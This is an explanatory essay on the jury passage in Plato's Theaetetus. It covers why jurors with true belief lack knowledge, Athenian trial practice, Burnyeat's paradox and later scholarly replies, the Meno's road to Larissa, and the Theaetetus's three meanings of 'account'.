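# Knowledge and Accidentally True Belief: Plato's Jury in the Theaetetus and Its Modern Descendants

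## What does Plato say about the jury that reaches the right verdict?

The *Theaetetus* is a dialogue by the Athenian philosopher Plato (c. 427–347 BC) about what knowledge is. In one short passage Socrates, its main speaker, argues that a jury can reach the right verdict about a robbery and still not know what happened, although somebody who saw the robbery could know. The jurors believe the truth, so true belief must fall short of knowledge, but philosophers still disagree about how. Many now approach the question through *accidentally true belief*, a belief that is true by luck, given how the believer came to hold it.

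### The dialogue and its three definitions

Plato probably wrote the *Theaetetus* around 369 BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*, but set it thirty years earlier, shortly before Socrates's trial and execution. Socrates talks with the mathematician Theodorus and his gifted pupil Theaetetus, who gives most of the answers. They are trying to define *epistēmē*, which most translators render as "knowledge", though some scholars prefer "understanding". Theaetetus first lists examples, such as geometry and cobbling, but Socrates rejects the list because he wants to know what the examples have in common, and Theaetetus then offers three definitions.

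Theaetetus first proposes that knowledge is perception. Socrates connects this with the sophist Protagoras's doctrine that man is the measure of all things, and attacks it at length. The decisive objection, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* sets it out, is that a person can think that a colour and a sound both *are*, and neither sight nor hearing can supply that thought. Theaetetus then proposes that knowledge is true judgement. Most of the discussion of this proposal concerns a side problem, how anyone can judge falsely. Five attempts to solve it fail before Socrates uses the jury to refute the definition itself. The last proposal is true judgement with an account (*logos*). Socrates tries three meanings of "account", and none works. The conversation ends without a definition, and Socrates leaves to face his accusers.

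"True judgement", "true opinion" and "true belief" all translate the Greek phrase *alēthēs doxa*. Here, "true belief" stands for all three and means taking something to be true when it is, whatever one's grounds.

### The passage, step by step

The jury passage in Plato's *Theaetetus* runs from 200d to 201c in the Renaissance edition whose page numbers and letters scholars use to cite Plato. After the attempts to explain false belief fail, Socrates asks again what knowledge is. Theaetetus repeats that it is true opinion, because true opinion is, in Harold North Fowler's 1921 translation, "free from error and all its results are fine and good". His reason is sensible, since on any given occasion a person who merely believes the truth will usually act as well as a person who knows it.

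Socrates replies that the whole profession of orators and lawyers shows that the definition is wrong. He calls these men, probably ironically, the greatest in wisdom. They persuade people by making them believe whatever the speaker wants, without teaching them anything. Socrates asks whether any teacher is clever enough to teach jurors the truth about a robbery or an assault adequately in the short time that the court's water-clock allows. Theaetetus thinks not, though he is sure that the orators can persuade them. The two agree that to persuade people is to make them believe something.

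Translators differ over who was absent from the crime. Fowler followed a manuscript reading on which there were no eyewitnesses at all. In John McDowell's version, which *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c* (Nawar 2013) adapts, the orators address people who were not there. McDowell's version fits better with what comes next, because Socrates then contrasts the jurors with an eyewitness.

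Socrates describes jurors whom orators have "justly persuaded" about matters that a person can know only by having seen them. The jurors judge from what they have heard and form a true belief. Socrates suggests that they have judged without knowledge, though what they believe is correct, given that they reached a good verdict. Theaetetus readily agrees. Socrates concludes that true belief and knowledge must be different, because if they were the same, even the best jurors could never believe correctly without knowing.

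In the last step, Plato's Greek text (*Θεαίτητος ἢ περὶ ἐπιστήμης*) has the words "and law courts" oddly placed between "true belief" and "knowledge". Fowler translates them as "in law courts", and McDowell omits them. The choice makes little difference to the argument, since a definition of knowledge has to hold everywhere, including in law courts.

Socrates denies that the jurors know, though he grants them both of the advantages Theaetetus claimed for true belief. They have made no mistake, and their belief has led to a good result, a correct verdict.

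### The argument in numbered form

Put in order, the reasoning looks like this:

1. If knowledge and true belief are the same thing, then anyone who has a true belief about a matter knows it.
2. There are matters that only a person who saw them can know.
3. Jurors who did not see such a matter, and have only heard about it, sometimes come to a true belief about it through just persuasion.
4. So some people have a true belief about a matter without knowing it (from 2 and 3).
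5. So knowledge and true belief are not the same thing (from 1 and 4).

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The jurors in premise 3 did not see the matter, so by premise 2 they do not know it. Yet they believe the truth about it, which gives step 4. By premise 1, step 4 would be false if knowledge and true belief were the same, so they are not the same. One such jury is enough. Socrates does not have to show that juries never know anything, or that knowledge in general requires seeing.

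Premise 1 spells out Theaetetus's definition, and premise 3 is hard to deny, because juries do sometimes reach the right verdict about things they never saw. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends mainly on premise 2, which Socrates does not defend in the passage. He puts it to Theaetetus inside a longer question, and Theaetetus accepts it. Readers who think a jury can know who committed a crime after hearing good evidence will want to reject this premise.

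Socrates's earlier remarks suggest replacing premise 2 with the claim that people do not know what an orator has persuaded them of in a short time, without teaching them. The argument is still valid if premise 3 is about jurors persuaded in this way. But it now rests on a different fault in the jurors, and the two explanations of why they lack knowledge are hard to reconcile.

The conclusion leaves open whether knowledge is true belief with something added, as Theaetetus proposes in his next speech, or a different kind of state.

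### What an Athenian jury heard

Plato's first readers knew the courts at first hand, and he takes for granted some features of a trial that matter to his argument. *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System* (Bers and Lanni 2003) describes panels of at least 201 men in the fourth century, and of 1,001, 1,501 or even 2,001 in some important cases. The jurors were ordinary citizens over thirty. A magistrate chosen by lot presided, but he did not instruct them in the law or stop a speaker who strayed from the point. The litigants spoke for themselves, often from a text that a hired speech-writer had prepared.

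Each side had a fixed amount of time, which officials measured by letting water run from one pot into another. Some private cases took less than an hour, and no trial lasted longer than a day. A plug stopped the water while someone read out laws and evidence, so the limit applied only to the speeches. On Socrates's view, limiting the speeches would do the most harm because, as Bers and Lanni explain, the evidence only reinforced a case that the litigant's speech had already made. The jurors got their account of the crime from two litigants who each badly wanted to win.

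Jurors had little chance to test the testimony they heard. In the fifth century, according to Bers and Lanni, witnesses testified in person and litigants could cross-examine them. By the time Plato wrote, the litigant drafted the statement and the witness came forward only to swear that it was true. Jurors had no turn to ask questions, though they could and did heckle, which let them tell one another what they thought of a witness. Lewis (1981) notes in *Knowledge and the Eyewitness* that scholars usually agree the jurors then voted without deliberating.

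Teaching somebody what happened would mean taking questions, going back over doubtful points and letting the learner check one claim against another. A timed speech to several hundred people allows for hardly any of this. Still, the argument does not depend on Athenian courts being bad, because Socrates says that even "the best of judges", in Fowler's translation, can be right without knowing.

### "From hearsay"

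Fowler and McDowell use the word "hearsay" to translate *ex akoēs*, literally "from hearing". Athenian law was supposed to exclude hearsay in the modern sense of a witness repeating gossip. In Demosthenes's *Against Stephanus II* (1939 translation), a litigant accuses a witness of swearing to the contents of a will that he had never seen anyone make. The litigant tells the jury that the law lets a man testify to what he knows or to things done in his presence, and that it admits hearsay only from someone who has died. People who were ill or abroad could submit written evidence.

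Two other speeches describe the same rule. The speaker of *Against Eubulides* adds that it covers even the most trifling charges, and the speaker of *Against Leochares* repeats the exception for the dead. Three litigants in three different suits therefore agree on the rule, though nothing formal prevented litigants from misrepresenting the law. Practice may have been looser. *Rumour and Hearsay Evidence in the Athenian Law-courts* argues that the courts would accept hearsay as long as the witness made it absolutely clear that it was hearsay. A witness who failed to do so could be accused of false witness.

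Lewis infers from the ban that *ex akoēs* cannot mean hearsay in the legal sense. He reads Plato as contrasting someone who saw the crime with a juror who must rely on what witnesses tell the court. If Kurihara is right, the ban is a weaker premise than Lewis thought. Lewis's conclusion still holds, because Plato contrasts the phrase with "one who has seen" in the same sentence.

This makes the case harder to dismiss. Even if every witness was present, saw clearly and tells the truth, so that the court has followed its own rule exactly, the jurors are still judging from what they hear. Athenian law required witnesses to have roughly the first-hand knowledge that Socrates says the jurors lack, and no court could have required it of jurors too.

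### Justly persuaded

Socrates' jurors have listened to both sides and been persuaded *dikaiōs*, "justly" or, in McDowell's version, "in accordance with justice", so they are in a very different position from a juror who tosses a coin. Socrates does not mention luck or accident, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes close to treating the passage as a story about a lucky guess when it sums the argument up as showing that "accidental true beliefs" are not knowledge.

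The word does not settle how much better their position is. It rules out bribery and other foul play. It may also suggest that the jurors gave the evidence its proper weight, but Plato does not say so. Lewis looked for a reference to good grounds in the word "adequately", the mention of the best juror and the idea that the jurors did their job well, but found that these fell well short of what such a reading requires. The claim that Plato's jurors have good reasons for their verdict is therefore an interpretation, though a natural one.

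### Belief, justification and three defects

Modern discussions of the case use terms that Plato did not have. *Belief* is taking something to be so, with or without certainty. A juror who is certain that the defendant is guilty believes it, and so does one who reaches that conclusion with some doubt. Plato's *doxa* is a little narrower, since earlier in the dialogue he describes it as the conclusion of the mind's silent conversation with itself. *Justification* is whatever makes a belief reasonable or well supported. On most modern views a justified belief can be false, as when honest and careful jurors convict an innocent man on evidence that would have convinced anybody.

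Philosophers disagree about what justification depends on. Two juries could hear the same speeches and testimony, one from an honest witness and the other from a liar, with no way of telling which they had heard. *Internalists* hold that justification depends only on what the believer can reflect on, so the two juries are equally justified. *Externalists* hold that it can also depend on facts outside the believer's awareness, such as whether the witness is reliable, so the jury with the honest witness may be better justified.

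These terms let us distinguish three things that might be wrong with a juror's true belief. Later writers often treat them as one, partly because an Athenian courtroom could easily produce all three at once.

One possible defect in the juror's belief is *lucky truth*. The belief is true only by chance, given how the juror formed it. An orator who can make people believe whatever he likes might just as easily have been working for the other side. Another is *bad reasons*. A juror might convict because the defendant sweated or the prosecutor wept, but both are weak evidence of who took the money. A third is *second-hand belief*, which rests on someone else's word.

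A true belief can be second-hand, rest on a bad reason, or be true by luck, and these faults do not always occur together. Suppose an eyewitness recognises the thief, whom she knows well, without knowing that the thief's identical twin was standing a few steps away. Her belief is first-hand and her reason is good, but she might easily have been looking at the wrong twin. A second eyewitness also had a clear view, but he ignores what he saw and names the culprit because he has always disliked the family. His belief rests on a bad reason, but it is not second-hand. A juror who hears several honest witnesses, each of whom stood close by in good light, has a second-hand belief that may have neither of the other faults.

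The juror whose belief is flawed only because it is second-hand is a difficult case, since many people would say that she knows who did it. If second-hand belief can never be knowledge, then hardly anyone knows when they were born, or anything that happened before that. Yet this is the only one of the three defects that Socrates names explicitly. His complaint that orators persuade without teaching suggests that the jurors have bad reasons, but he does not say so. Nor does he mention luck, which the reader has to infer from the orators' power to produce any belief they please.

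## Why do the jurors not know?

Socrates gives two reasons for denying that the jurors know what happened. There was too little time to teach them, and they did not see the crime. These reasons seem to conflict, because the first suggests that a longer trial could have given the jurors knowledge, but if only eyewitnesses can know what happened, no trial could have.

Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, set out the conflict in *Socrates and the Jury* (1980). Much of the later work on the passage is a response to him, and scholars disagree about which step of his reasoning to reject.

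### Burnyeat's paradox

Written out, the reasoning has five steps:

1. The jurors do not know what happened, because nobody could teach it to them adequately in the time that the water-clock allows.
2. So if the court had allowed enough time, somebody could have taught them.
3. Anyone who learns something from a teacher knows it.
4. So, given enough time, the jurors could have come to know what happened without having seen it.
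5. Only a person who saw what happened can know it.

Steps 4 and 5 cannot both be true. Step 5 is close to Socrates's own words. Step 3 also has support in the dialogue, since Socrates describes teaching as handing over knowledge a few pages earlier, at 198b. Step 2 is the least secure, because even if nobody could do a thing in the time available, it does not strictly follow that somebody could do it in longer. But it would be odd to remark that no locksmith could open a door in one minute if the door were only painted on a wall. Socrates's complaint about the clock would be odd in the same way if no amount of time could help the jurors.

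The conflict matters because the two reasons imply different faults in the jurors' belief. If the jurors don't know because time is too short, they lack good reasons, and a longer trial could supply them. If they don't know because they didn't see the crime, their belief falls short simply because it is second-hand, and nothing can fix that. On this second view, a woman who watched the robbery in broad daylight could spend a week answering her brother's questions about it, and he still would not know what happened.

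### From "she knows that he did it" to "he did it"

Burnyeat found a further difficulty, which arises from step 5 alone. Knowledge is *factive*, meaning that nobody can know something false. Suppose that a neighbour saw Callias take the money, and that a juror knows that she knows he took it. Because knowledge is factive, the juror can deduce that Callias took the money. People who competently deduce something from what they know normally come to know it, so the juror knows that Callias took the money despite having seen nothing. The same inference, from "she knows that *p*" to "*p*", works for any *p*.

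Longworth (2015), in *Learning from Theaetetus*, accepts that there is a difficulty here but argues that Burnyeat needs one more assumption, namely that a juror who did not see the theft can find out that the neighbour knows Callias took the money. A defender of step 5 could reject this assumption and say that the juror may know that the neighbour knows *whether* Callias took the money, because she was standing there with her eyes open, but can never know that she knows that Callias took it. This position is consistent but very hard to believe, since it implies that only another eyewitness could discover what an eyewitness knows about a crime.

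### One letter at 201b

How badly all this counts against Socrates depends partly on whether only the jurors were absent from the crime, as in McDowell's translation, or there were no eyewitnesses at all, as in Fowler's. The translations differ because McDowell's Greek text has the pronoun *toutous* where Fowler's has *toutois*. Nawar points out that on either text it is the litigants who cannot teach and the jurors who cannot learn, for lack of time. That is right about the time limit, but the choice of text does affect whether there were any eyewitnesses.

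If nobody saw the crime, we can explain the jurors' ignorance without ruling out second-hand knowledge. The litigants had no eyewitness to learn from, so they had no knowledge to pass on. Longworth, who quotes a translation with "no eye-witnesses", relies on this to argue that an orator can fail to teach because nothing connects him to anyone who saw what happened. But the victim of an assault is normally present at it, and the attacker always is, so "no eyewitnesses" can only mean no bystanders. At least one of the two men addressing the jury may still have seen the crime.

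In McDowell's translation, there may have been plenty of truthful bystanders, and the jurors still fail to know. Laidlaw-Johnson's *A Combined Doctrine of Knowledge for Plato* quotes a third translation, "which the hearers had not witnessed", and it agrees with McDowell's on this point. Neither translation weakens Burnyeat's paradox.

### Persuading and teaching

Burnyeat thought the simplest solution was to reject step 3. On this view, somebody with more time might teach the jurors what happened, but they would gain a well-founded true belief, not knowledge. This preserves the point about eyewitnesses. Longworth objects that the link between teaching and knowledge seems solid, and that Socrates affirms it at 198b. Other dialogues also support the link.

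In the *Gorgias* (454c–455a), Socrates gets the orator Gorgias to agree that learning something differs from coming to believe it, because a belief, unlike knowledge, can be false. People who have learned and people who merely believe have both been persuaded, so there must be two kinds of persuasion, one that produces knowledge and one that produces only belief. Oratory in the law courts is the second kind. Socrates adds that an orator could hardly teach so large a crowd such important matters in a short time.

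The *Gorgias* passage closely resembles the jury passage, even in mentioning the shortage of time, but its subject is different. The orators in the *Gorgias* speak about right and wrong, which nobody learns by witnessing an event, so more time might help. In the *Theaetetus* Plato makes the same complaint about a robbery trial, where it fits less well. Lewis notes another mark of persuasion in the *Gorgias*, that the persuader himself lacks knowledge of his subject (458e–459c). This does not carry over either, since a man on trial for robbery generally knows whether he did it.

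Plato contrasts teaching with persuasion again in the *Timaeus* (51e), where understanding comes about through teaching and true belief through persuasion. The speaker adds that persuasion cannot shift understanding, and that only the gods and a few human beings have it. Someone who happens to see a mugging does not thereby gain understanding of this kind. The passage therefore confirms that Plato took the difference between teaching and persuasion seriously, but it does not help explain why the eyewitness in the *Theaetetus* knows.

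Laidlaw-Johnson tries to accommodate both by giving up step 2. On this account Plato recognises two sorts of knowledge. One is knowledge of the Forms, unchanging natures such as equality and beauty, which the soul knew before birth and a person can recollect. Teaching can help by showing a student examples and removing contradictions from his beliefs, but it takes years. The other is knowledge of objects and events in the world, which requires perceiving them as well as grasping the relevant Forms. The jurors did not perceive the robbery, and no teaching can change that, so no trial would be long enough. Sarah Broadie (2016), in *The Knowledge Unacknowledged in the Theaetetus*, also denies that a longer hearing would have helped, arguing that a robbery is not a teachable subject.

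Denying step 2 removes the contradiction, but it also turns Socrates's complaint about the clock into the remark about the painted door. Another problem with Laidlaw-Johnson's version is that even the eyewitness must have recollected some Forms to know what happened, and Socrates mentions no Forms in the passage. Lewis observes that scholars usually take Plato to rely on as few outside assumptions as he can in the *Theaetetus*, and he warns against giving Socrates a stricter notion of knowledge than the argument needs.

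### What can only an eyewitness know?

The remaining replies concentrate on step 5. Jonathan Barnes, answering Burnyeat in 1980, named the idea behind it an *epistemic category*, meaning a class of truths that people can know in only one way. A truth belongs to the eyewitness category if people can know it only by having seen it to be so. Mathematics could have a similar category, made up of truths that people can know only by following a proof.

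Longworth argues from modest premises that if every truth belongs to a category with its own required way of being known, then nobody ever comes to know anything by being told. This would be alarming, since a traveller who asks a guard when the train leaves would not know the answer even after the guard had told him correctly. The first premise is that hearing that something is so is not the same as seeing it, and does not put the hearer in a position to see or prove it. The second is that no truth can be known *only* by hearing it from others, since somebody has to find it out before anyone can pass it on. Hearing about a truth is therefore never the required way of knowing it.

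Socrates does not have to go so far. Lewis holds that the Greek allows two readings of "matters which only an eyewitness can know". The phrase may cover all past events that the jurors did not see, so that only eyewitnesses ever know about any of them. Many readers have taken Plato this way, at least since Friedrich Schleiermacher's introduction to the dialogue in 1817. Or it may cover a narrower class of events and leave others that a jury can know about. For example, jurors can look at a broken lock to learn whether someone forced a chest open, but they have nothing to look at if the question is which of two brothers snatched a purse in an alley and left no trace. On the narrower reading, Socrates is talking only about cases like the purse.

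Lewis also gives a reason to doubt that Plato's contemporaries thought jurors could never know. He says modern courts tend to assume that only an eyewitness can strictly know, and they ask jurors for a well-justified belief instead. They support this standard with rules about who may serve on a jury and what jurors may hear. Athens lacked most of these safeguards, so Lewis thinks it probably lacked the assumption too. This is weak evidence about Plato's own view, because he did not think highly of Athenian courts and could easily have held a view of knowledge that their procedures did not reflect.

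Nawar takes the narrower reading and uses it to dissolve the paradox. Someone who says that some illnesses are curable only by a doctor implies that others get better without one. In the same way, speaking of matters that a person can know only by seeing them implies that there are other matters a person can know without seeing them. Nawar proposes that Socrates's two reasons apply to different facts. Only an eyewitness can know some facts, but for the rest, learning from a teacher may be enough.

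This shows that Socrates is not committed to a contradiction about knowledge in general. But it does not separate his two reasons, because he applies both to the same kind of crime, a robbery or an assault that the jurors did not see. Nawar also has a better answer, which is that the point about persuasion is a fallback. Even if the jurors could know about the robbery without having seen it, a short burst of rhetoric would not give them that knowledge. Lawyers often argue this way. A defendant may plead that he was not at the scene and that, if he was, he never touched anybody, and nobody accuses him of contradicting himself. Plato gives the reasons in the opposite order, starting with the lack of time, but the argument works equally well. There was no time to teach the jurors, and in any case they would have had to see the crime for themselves.

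Narrowing the category does not remove Burnyeat's further difficulty. The inference from "she knows that *p*" to "*p*" raises it as long as there is one fact that only eyewitnesses can know. Even if the purse in the alley is the only such case, a juror who knows that the neighbour knows which brother took it can work out who took it. A narrower category produces fewer strange results but does not explain why there should be any. Nawar himself makes a related complaint about Barnes, whose categories avoid inconsistency but look arbitrary until someone says what they have in common.

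It is also unclear why the requirement should be exactly this strong. As Longworth notes, a rule that a person must be able to see the event *now* would make knowledge by memory impossible, a difficulty raised earlier in the dialogue (163d–164b). A rule that *somebody* must have seen it would allow the jurors to gain knowledge from a witness. Socrates's words fall between these two rules. They allow an eyewitness to keep her knowledge in memory until the trial but not to pass it to the jurors by testifying, and he gives no reason for treating memory and testimony differently.

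### Deleting the clause or loosening it

Barnes also proposed a blunter solution, deleting the words about what only an eyewitness can know. The jurors would then lack knowledge because the orators persuaded them without teaching them, and the paradox would disappear along with step 5.

Longworth gives three objections to deleting the words, two of which come from James Stramel's *A New Verdict on the 'Jury Passage'* (1989). First, the passage has already raised the question of who was present, so the words are unlikely to be a slip. Second, they rule out the possibility that some of the jurors saw the crime and know about it in that way. Third, Longworth thinks that without them it is unclear why jurors who decide "upon hearsay" should lack knowledge. This last objection is the weakest, because Barnes can reply that Socrates has just explained that orators do not teach. The other two are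 enough to make deletion a last resort, which needs a better reason than that the words make the argument harder.

Stramel's own solution is less drastic. He takes Socrates to mean that the jurors know what happened only if someone taught them or they saw it. Socrates then rules out both, since the jurors were not there and the court allowed no time for teaching. On this reading the argument needs both reasons, and neither undermines the other. It also allows that the brother who spends a week questioning the eyewitness could know what happened, which makes Socrates' position much easier to defend.

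Stramel's reading conflicts with what Socrates says. In McDowell's translation, the matters can be known "only if one has seen them and not otherwise", which rules out learning from a teacher. Nawar reports that Stramel asks readers to overlook these words out of charity. Nawar also objects that an either-or condition is no better than Theaetetus's list of geometry and cobbling, because Stramel does not say what seeing and learning from a teacher have in common. Nawar can fairly ask for more explanation, but the objection does not refute Stramel. Socrates demanded a single account of what knowledge *is*, but here he is only showing that one proposed account fails, and a rough list of the ways jurors might have come to know about a robbery is enough for that.

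### Jurors as puppets

Nawar supplies the missing common feature. He attributes to Plato the view that a person knows something only if she gets it right through her own cognitive capacity or virtue. Modern virtue epistemologists hold similar views, but Nawar's evidence is the language Plato uses to describe who is responsible when someone comes to believe something.

The orators in the jury passage can make people believe whatever they please, and in the *Euthydemus* Socrates likens speech-writing, which charms juries and crowds, to charming snakes and scorpions. Nawar compares such persuasion to hypnosis. If a hypnotist gets a man to believe that there are fifteen planets, we explain the belief by the hypnotist's skill, not the man's. But when a learner gets something right, Plato credits the learner. In the *Meno* an enslaved boy works out a geometrical truth by answering Socrates's questions,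 and Socrates insists that the boy found it in himself.

Seeing looks like a problem for this account, because when a woman sees a black cat and thinks that it is black, her judgement seems to be due mostly to the cat. Nawar replies with an earlier argument from the *Theaetetus* (184b–186e), in which Socrates says that we see *through* the eyes and *with* the soul, and that only the soul can grasp that something is so. On this view, the eyewitness's own mind produces her judgement about what she sees. So the eyewitness and the learner, unlike the jurors, get things right by their own efforts.

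The account identifies something the eyewitness and the learner have in common, and it accounts for Socrates's claim that the art of the orators shows Theaetetus to be wrong. It also explains why the clock matters, since in a longer and more searching hearing the jurors could reach a verdict that was really theirs. Nawar can therefore admit that Athenian jurors were sometimes shrewd while holding that they had no opportunity to use their shrewdness.

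Longworth argues that Nawar's distinction between active and passive does not separate the juror from the eyewitness. A juror must understand a speech and accept it before it can persuade him, and both take cognitive capacities. The cat is surely also one cause of the woman's belief that it is black. If the believer's own capacity need only be one of the causes, both the juror and the eyewitness pass, but if it must be the *only* cause, both fail.

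The boy in the *Meno* also cannot show that learning from a teacher is active, because he is an example of knowledge without teaching. Socrates says that the boy will come to know "without having been taught but only questioned" (85d). Longworth suggests that Plato withholds the word "teaching" because Socrates does not *tell* the boy the answers. If he had, the boy would have been much more passive. Nawar could reply that Plato often uses "teaching" for questioning that leads a student to see something for himself, but he would then need another passage to prove it.

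Longworth's most damaging objection concerns careful jurors. Suppose two jurors are equally alert and critical. The first listens to a speaker who knows what happened and wants to explain it. The second listens to a speaker who sounds exactly the same but does not know what happened, and just happens to be right. Both jurors use their abilities to the full, and both end up with a true belief. If only the first juror comes to know, the difference cannot lie in how well they used their own minds. Nawar claims only that using one's own capacity is *necessary* for knowledge, so the case does not contradict him outright. But he introduced this condition to explain the difference between teaching and persuading, and the case shows that it cannot explain the whole difference.

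### Somebody must have seen it

Since the speaker's position matters as well as the hearer's, Longworth considers a weaker version of step 5, on which there may be facts that nobody can know unless *somebody* has perceived them. A juror could then know who took the purse without having been in the alley, as long as somebody else was there. This version doesn't conflict with step 4, and it allows the inference from "she knows that *p*" to "*p*".

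Longworth recognises that the condition is too weak as it stands. It would be satisfied if a bystander saw the robbery, went home and said nothing, while a juror in the courtroom picked the right brother by chance. Longworth therefore adds that an unbroken chain of competent speakers and hearers must connect the juror with the person who saw it. This lets him repair Stramel's reading, because someone now counts as a teacher only if he stands in such a chain. Anyone who knows about the robbery must then have either seen it or learned about it through a chain that goes back to someone who did.

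This is the most believable of the proposals about when jurors know things, but as a reading of Plato it has the same problem as Stramel's. In Plato's Greek, knowledge of these matters is possible only "for one who has seen", and the would-be knower must be the one who has seen.

### The reading that fits the text best

The narrower reading, which Lewis allows and Nawar adopts, fits the words best, with the orators' failure to teach as a separate ground. On this reading, a person can know some facts, including who committed the robbery in Socrates's example, only by having seen them. The jurors did not see the robbery, and in any case the court gave them nothing better than persuasion. This reading requires no deletions from the text and keeps the plain meaning of "not otherwise". It also does not require Socrates to hold that all knowledge is perception, which he has already rejected, or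 that nobody can learn anything from anyone else.

On this reading, the argument depends on a premise that has no defence and is probably false. Socrates never says why an honest eyewitness cannot give a careful listener knowledge of what she saw, and Burnyeat's inference from "she knows that he did it" to "he did it" suggests that she can. The complaint about the clock also becomes a little misleading, since it implies that more time would have helped when it would not have. Readers who find these problems too serious can follow Stramel, with Longworth's repair, and give the jurors' lack of knowledge a better explanation, but they then have to accept that Plato wrote "only" when he should not have.

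## What did Plato think must be added to true belief?

Plato gives his most direct answer in the *Meno*, an earlier dialogue about whether virtue can be taught. There, Socrates says that true beliefs turn into knowledge when a person ties them down by working out the reason why. In the *Theaetetus*, he examines a similar proposal, that knowledge is true belief with an account, but can't make it work.

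### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno* (97a–98a), Socrates rejects his earlier assumption that only a person with knowledge can guide others well. Suppose one man knows the way to the city of Larissa, and another has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. The second man will be just as good a guide. Meno objects that the man who knows will always be right, while the other will be right only sometimes. Socrates replies that a man with a true opinion is right for as long as he holds it. Meno then wonders why people prize knowledge more than true opinion, and why the two are different at all.

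Socrates answers with a joke about the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works could move. Such a statue is worth a great deal if it is tied down but little if it isn't, because it runs away. True opinions likewise do only good while they stay, but they "run away out of the human soul" until somebody fastens them with *aitias logismos*, which W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation renders as "causal reasoning". Once fastened, they become knowledge and last. Socrates adds that he is only guessing about much of this, but that the difference between knowledge and true opinion is one of the few things he would claim to know.

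Wedgwood, in *Plato's Theory of Knowledge*, follows Bernard Williams in taking the point about lasting to be about reasons. Knowledge, unlike mere opinion, does not easily give way to new evidence or further thought. If a confident stranger tells the two guides that the road goes somewhere else, the one who has never been to Larissa may sensibly change his mind, while the one who has made the journey will ignore the stranger. The point is harder to read as one about memory, because people forget things they know all the time.

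Wedgwood points out that a person may lose a belief either because it was badly supported all along or because misleading evidence turned up against a well-supported belief. In the second case she had a true belief and good grounds for it, and yet, on Plato's view, she never had knowledge. Her luck differs from the kind people usually find in the jury, since the jurors are lucky that their belief is true, whereas she was lucky to have kept hers as long as she did. A tether that keeps a belief in place need not rule out the jurors' kind of luck, because a juror who got the verdict right by accident may be too stubborn ever to change his mind. So it matters that Socrates's tether is reasoning and not just anything that holds a belief in place.

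### What the reasoning looks like

Socrates says that the tethering is recollection, which refers back to his geometry lesson with the enslaved boy. The boy has to find the side of a square with twice the area of one whose sides are 2 feet long, so he needs an area of 8 square feet. He first tries a side of 4, which gives 16, and then a side of 3, which gives 9. The right answer is the diagonal of the original square. If four copies of that square form one large square, a diagonal across each copy can make one side of a tilted square in the middle. The tilted square contains half of each copy, so its area is four halves of 4, or 8.

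A person who follows this can see *why* the diagonal is the right length. Wolfsdorf, in *Plato's Conception of Knowledge*, holds that the boy has a true belief but doesn't adequately grasp why it is true, which is why Socrates stops short of saying that he knows.

The road to Larissa fits much less well. There is no proof that a road leads to Larissa, and the man who knows the way seems to know it from having travelled it, as the eyewitness knows about the robbery from having seen it. Wedgwood suggests that Plato may have wanted knowledge to be impossible to undermine under any circumstances, which would rule out everything we learn through the senses. The guide would then "know" the road only in a loose, everyday sense. Wedgwood thinks Plato sometimes uses the Greek words for knowing this way, but it is awkward for him to do so in the very example that introduces the distinction.

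### Socrates's dream

In the *Theaetetus*, after the jury example refutes the definition of knowledge as true belief, Theaetetus remembers hearing someone say that knowledge is true belief with a *logos*, or account. Socrates responds with a theory he says he heard as if in a dream (201d–202c). On this theory, everything is made of elements, which we can perceive and name but not explain. We can give an account of a complex thing by combining the names of its elements, so complex things are knowable and elements are not. A person with a true belief but no account lacks knowledge because, in Benjamin Jowett's translation, he "cannot give and receive a reason" for it.

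Socrates tests the theory on the first syllable of his name, SO. If the syllable is just the two letters, nobody can know it without knowing S and O, so the letters must be knowable after all. If it is a single new thing without parts, it is as simple as a letter, and nobody can give an account of it either. Either way, the syllable is no more knowable than its letters. Experience also counts against the theory, since children learning to read start with the letters, and harp players have to learn which string makes which note.

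Most scholars take this to be a refutation. Patramanis (2023), in *Knowledge In Terms of Logos In Plato's Theaetetus*, reads it as an amendment to the theory, which had left out the order of the elements. SO and OS have the same letters, so listing the letters isn't enough to give an account of the syllable.

### Three meanings of "account"

Socrates then asks what a *logos* could be, and considers three possibilities.

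The first is speech, or putting one's thought into words (206d–e). This requirement is far too easy to meet, since almost anybody who has a true belief can state it. By this standard, a juror would know who committed the robbery as soon as he announced his verdict.

The second is a list of the thing's elements (206e–208b). Socrates imagines a pupil learning to write. When the pupil writes "Theaetetus", he correctly begins with TH and E. But when he writes "Theodorus", which begins with the same syllable, he thinks he should write T and E, and does. (TH is a single letter in Greek, so he has picked the wrong letter, not left one out.) Theaetetus agrees that this pupil does not know the syllable, even when he gets it right. The pupil could be in the same position with the second, third and fourth syllables. He could then write "Theaetetus" correctly, going through every letter in order, without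 knowing any of its syllables. He would have a true belief about how to write the name and a complete list of its elements, but he would not have knowledge.

Patramanis argues that the pupil is more like a parrot, able to produce the account without understanding it, than someone who spells the name correctly by chance. That seems right, because the pupil may well have memorized this one name and be certain to spell it correctly every time. But his mistake with "Theodorus" shows that he has not grasped what the two names have in common, so Socrates does not think being reliably right about one case is enough for knowledge.

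The third meaning is a mark that distinguishes the thing from everything else (208c–210a). The sun, for example, is the brightest of the heavenly bodies that go round the earth. Socrates at first finds this promising, but rejects it on closer inspection because to have a belief about Theaetetus in particular, he must already have in mind something that sets Theaetetus apart. If he thinks only of a man with a nose, eyes and a mouth, he is thinking no more of Theaetetus than of Theodorus. Adding a snub nose and bulging eyes doesn't help, because Socrates has those too. He needs to remember *this* snub nose as different from all the others he has seen. Anyone with a true belief about Theaetetus therefore already has a distinguishing mark in mind, and would gain nothing by adding one.

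### The circle

A defender of the third meaning might reply that the believer must *know* the distinguishing mark, not just have a true belief about it. But then, Socrates says, knowledge turns out to be true belief plus knowledge of the difference (209e–210a), and a definition of knowledge cannot use the word "knowledge". Socrates extends the complaint to knowledge "of difference or of anything else whatsoever", and Patramanis concludes that the argument defeats the definition whatever *logos* means.

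It does not quite do that, because the first half of the argument works only for distinguishing marks. A true belief that the diagonal gives the right square does not already contain a true belief about why it does, so the definition could require both beliefs without being empty or circular. But the belief about the explanation could itself be a lucky guess. Suppose a juror guesses, correctly, that Callias took the money and that he took it to pay a gambling debt. The juror now has a true belief and a true explanation, but he does not know that Callias did it. The obvious remedy is to require that he know the explanation, but that makes the definition circular again.

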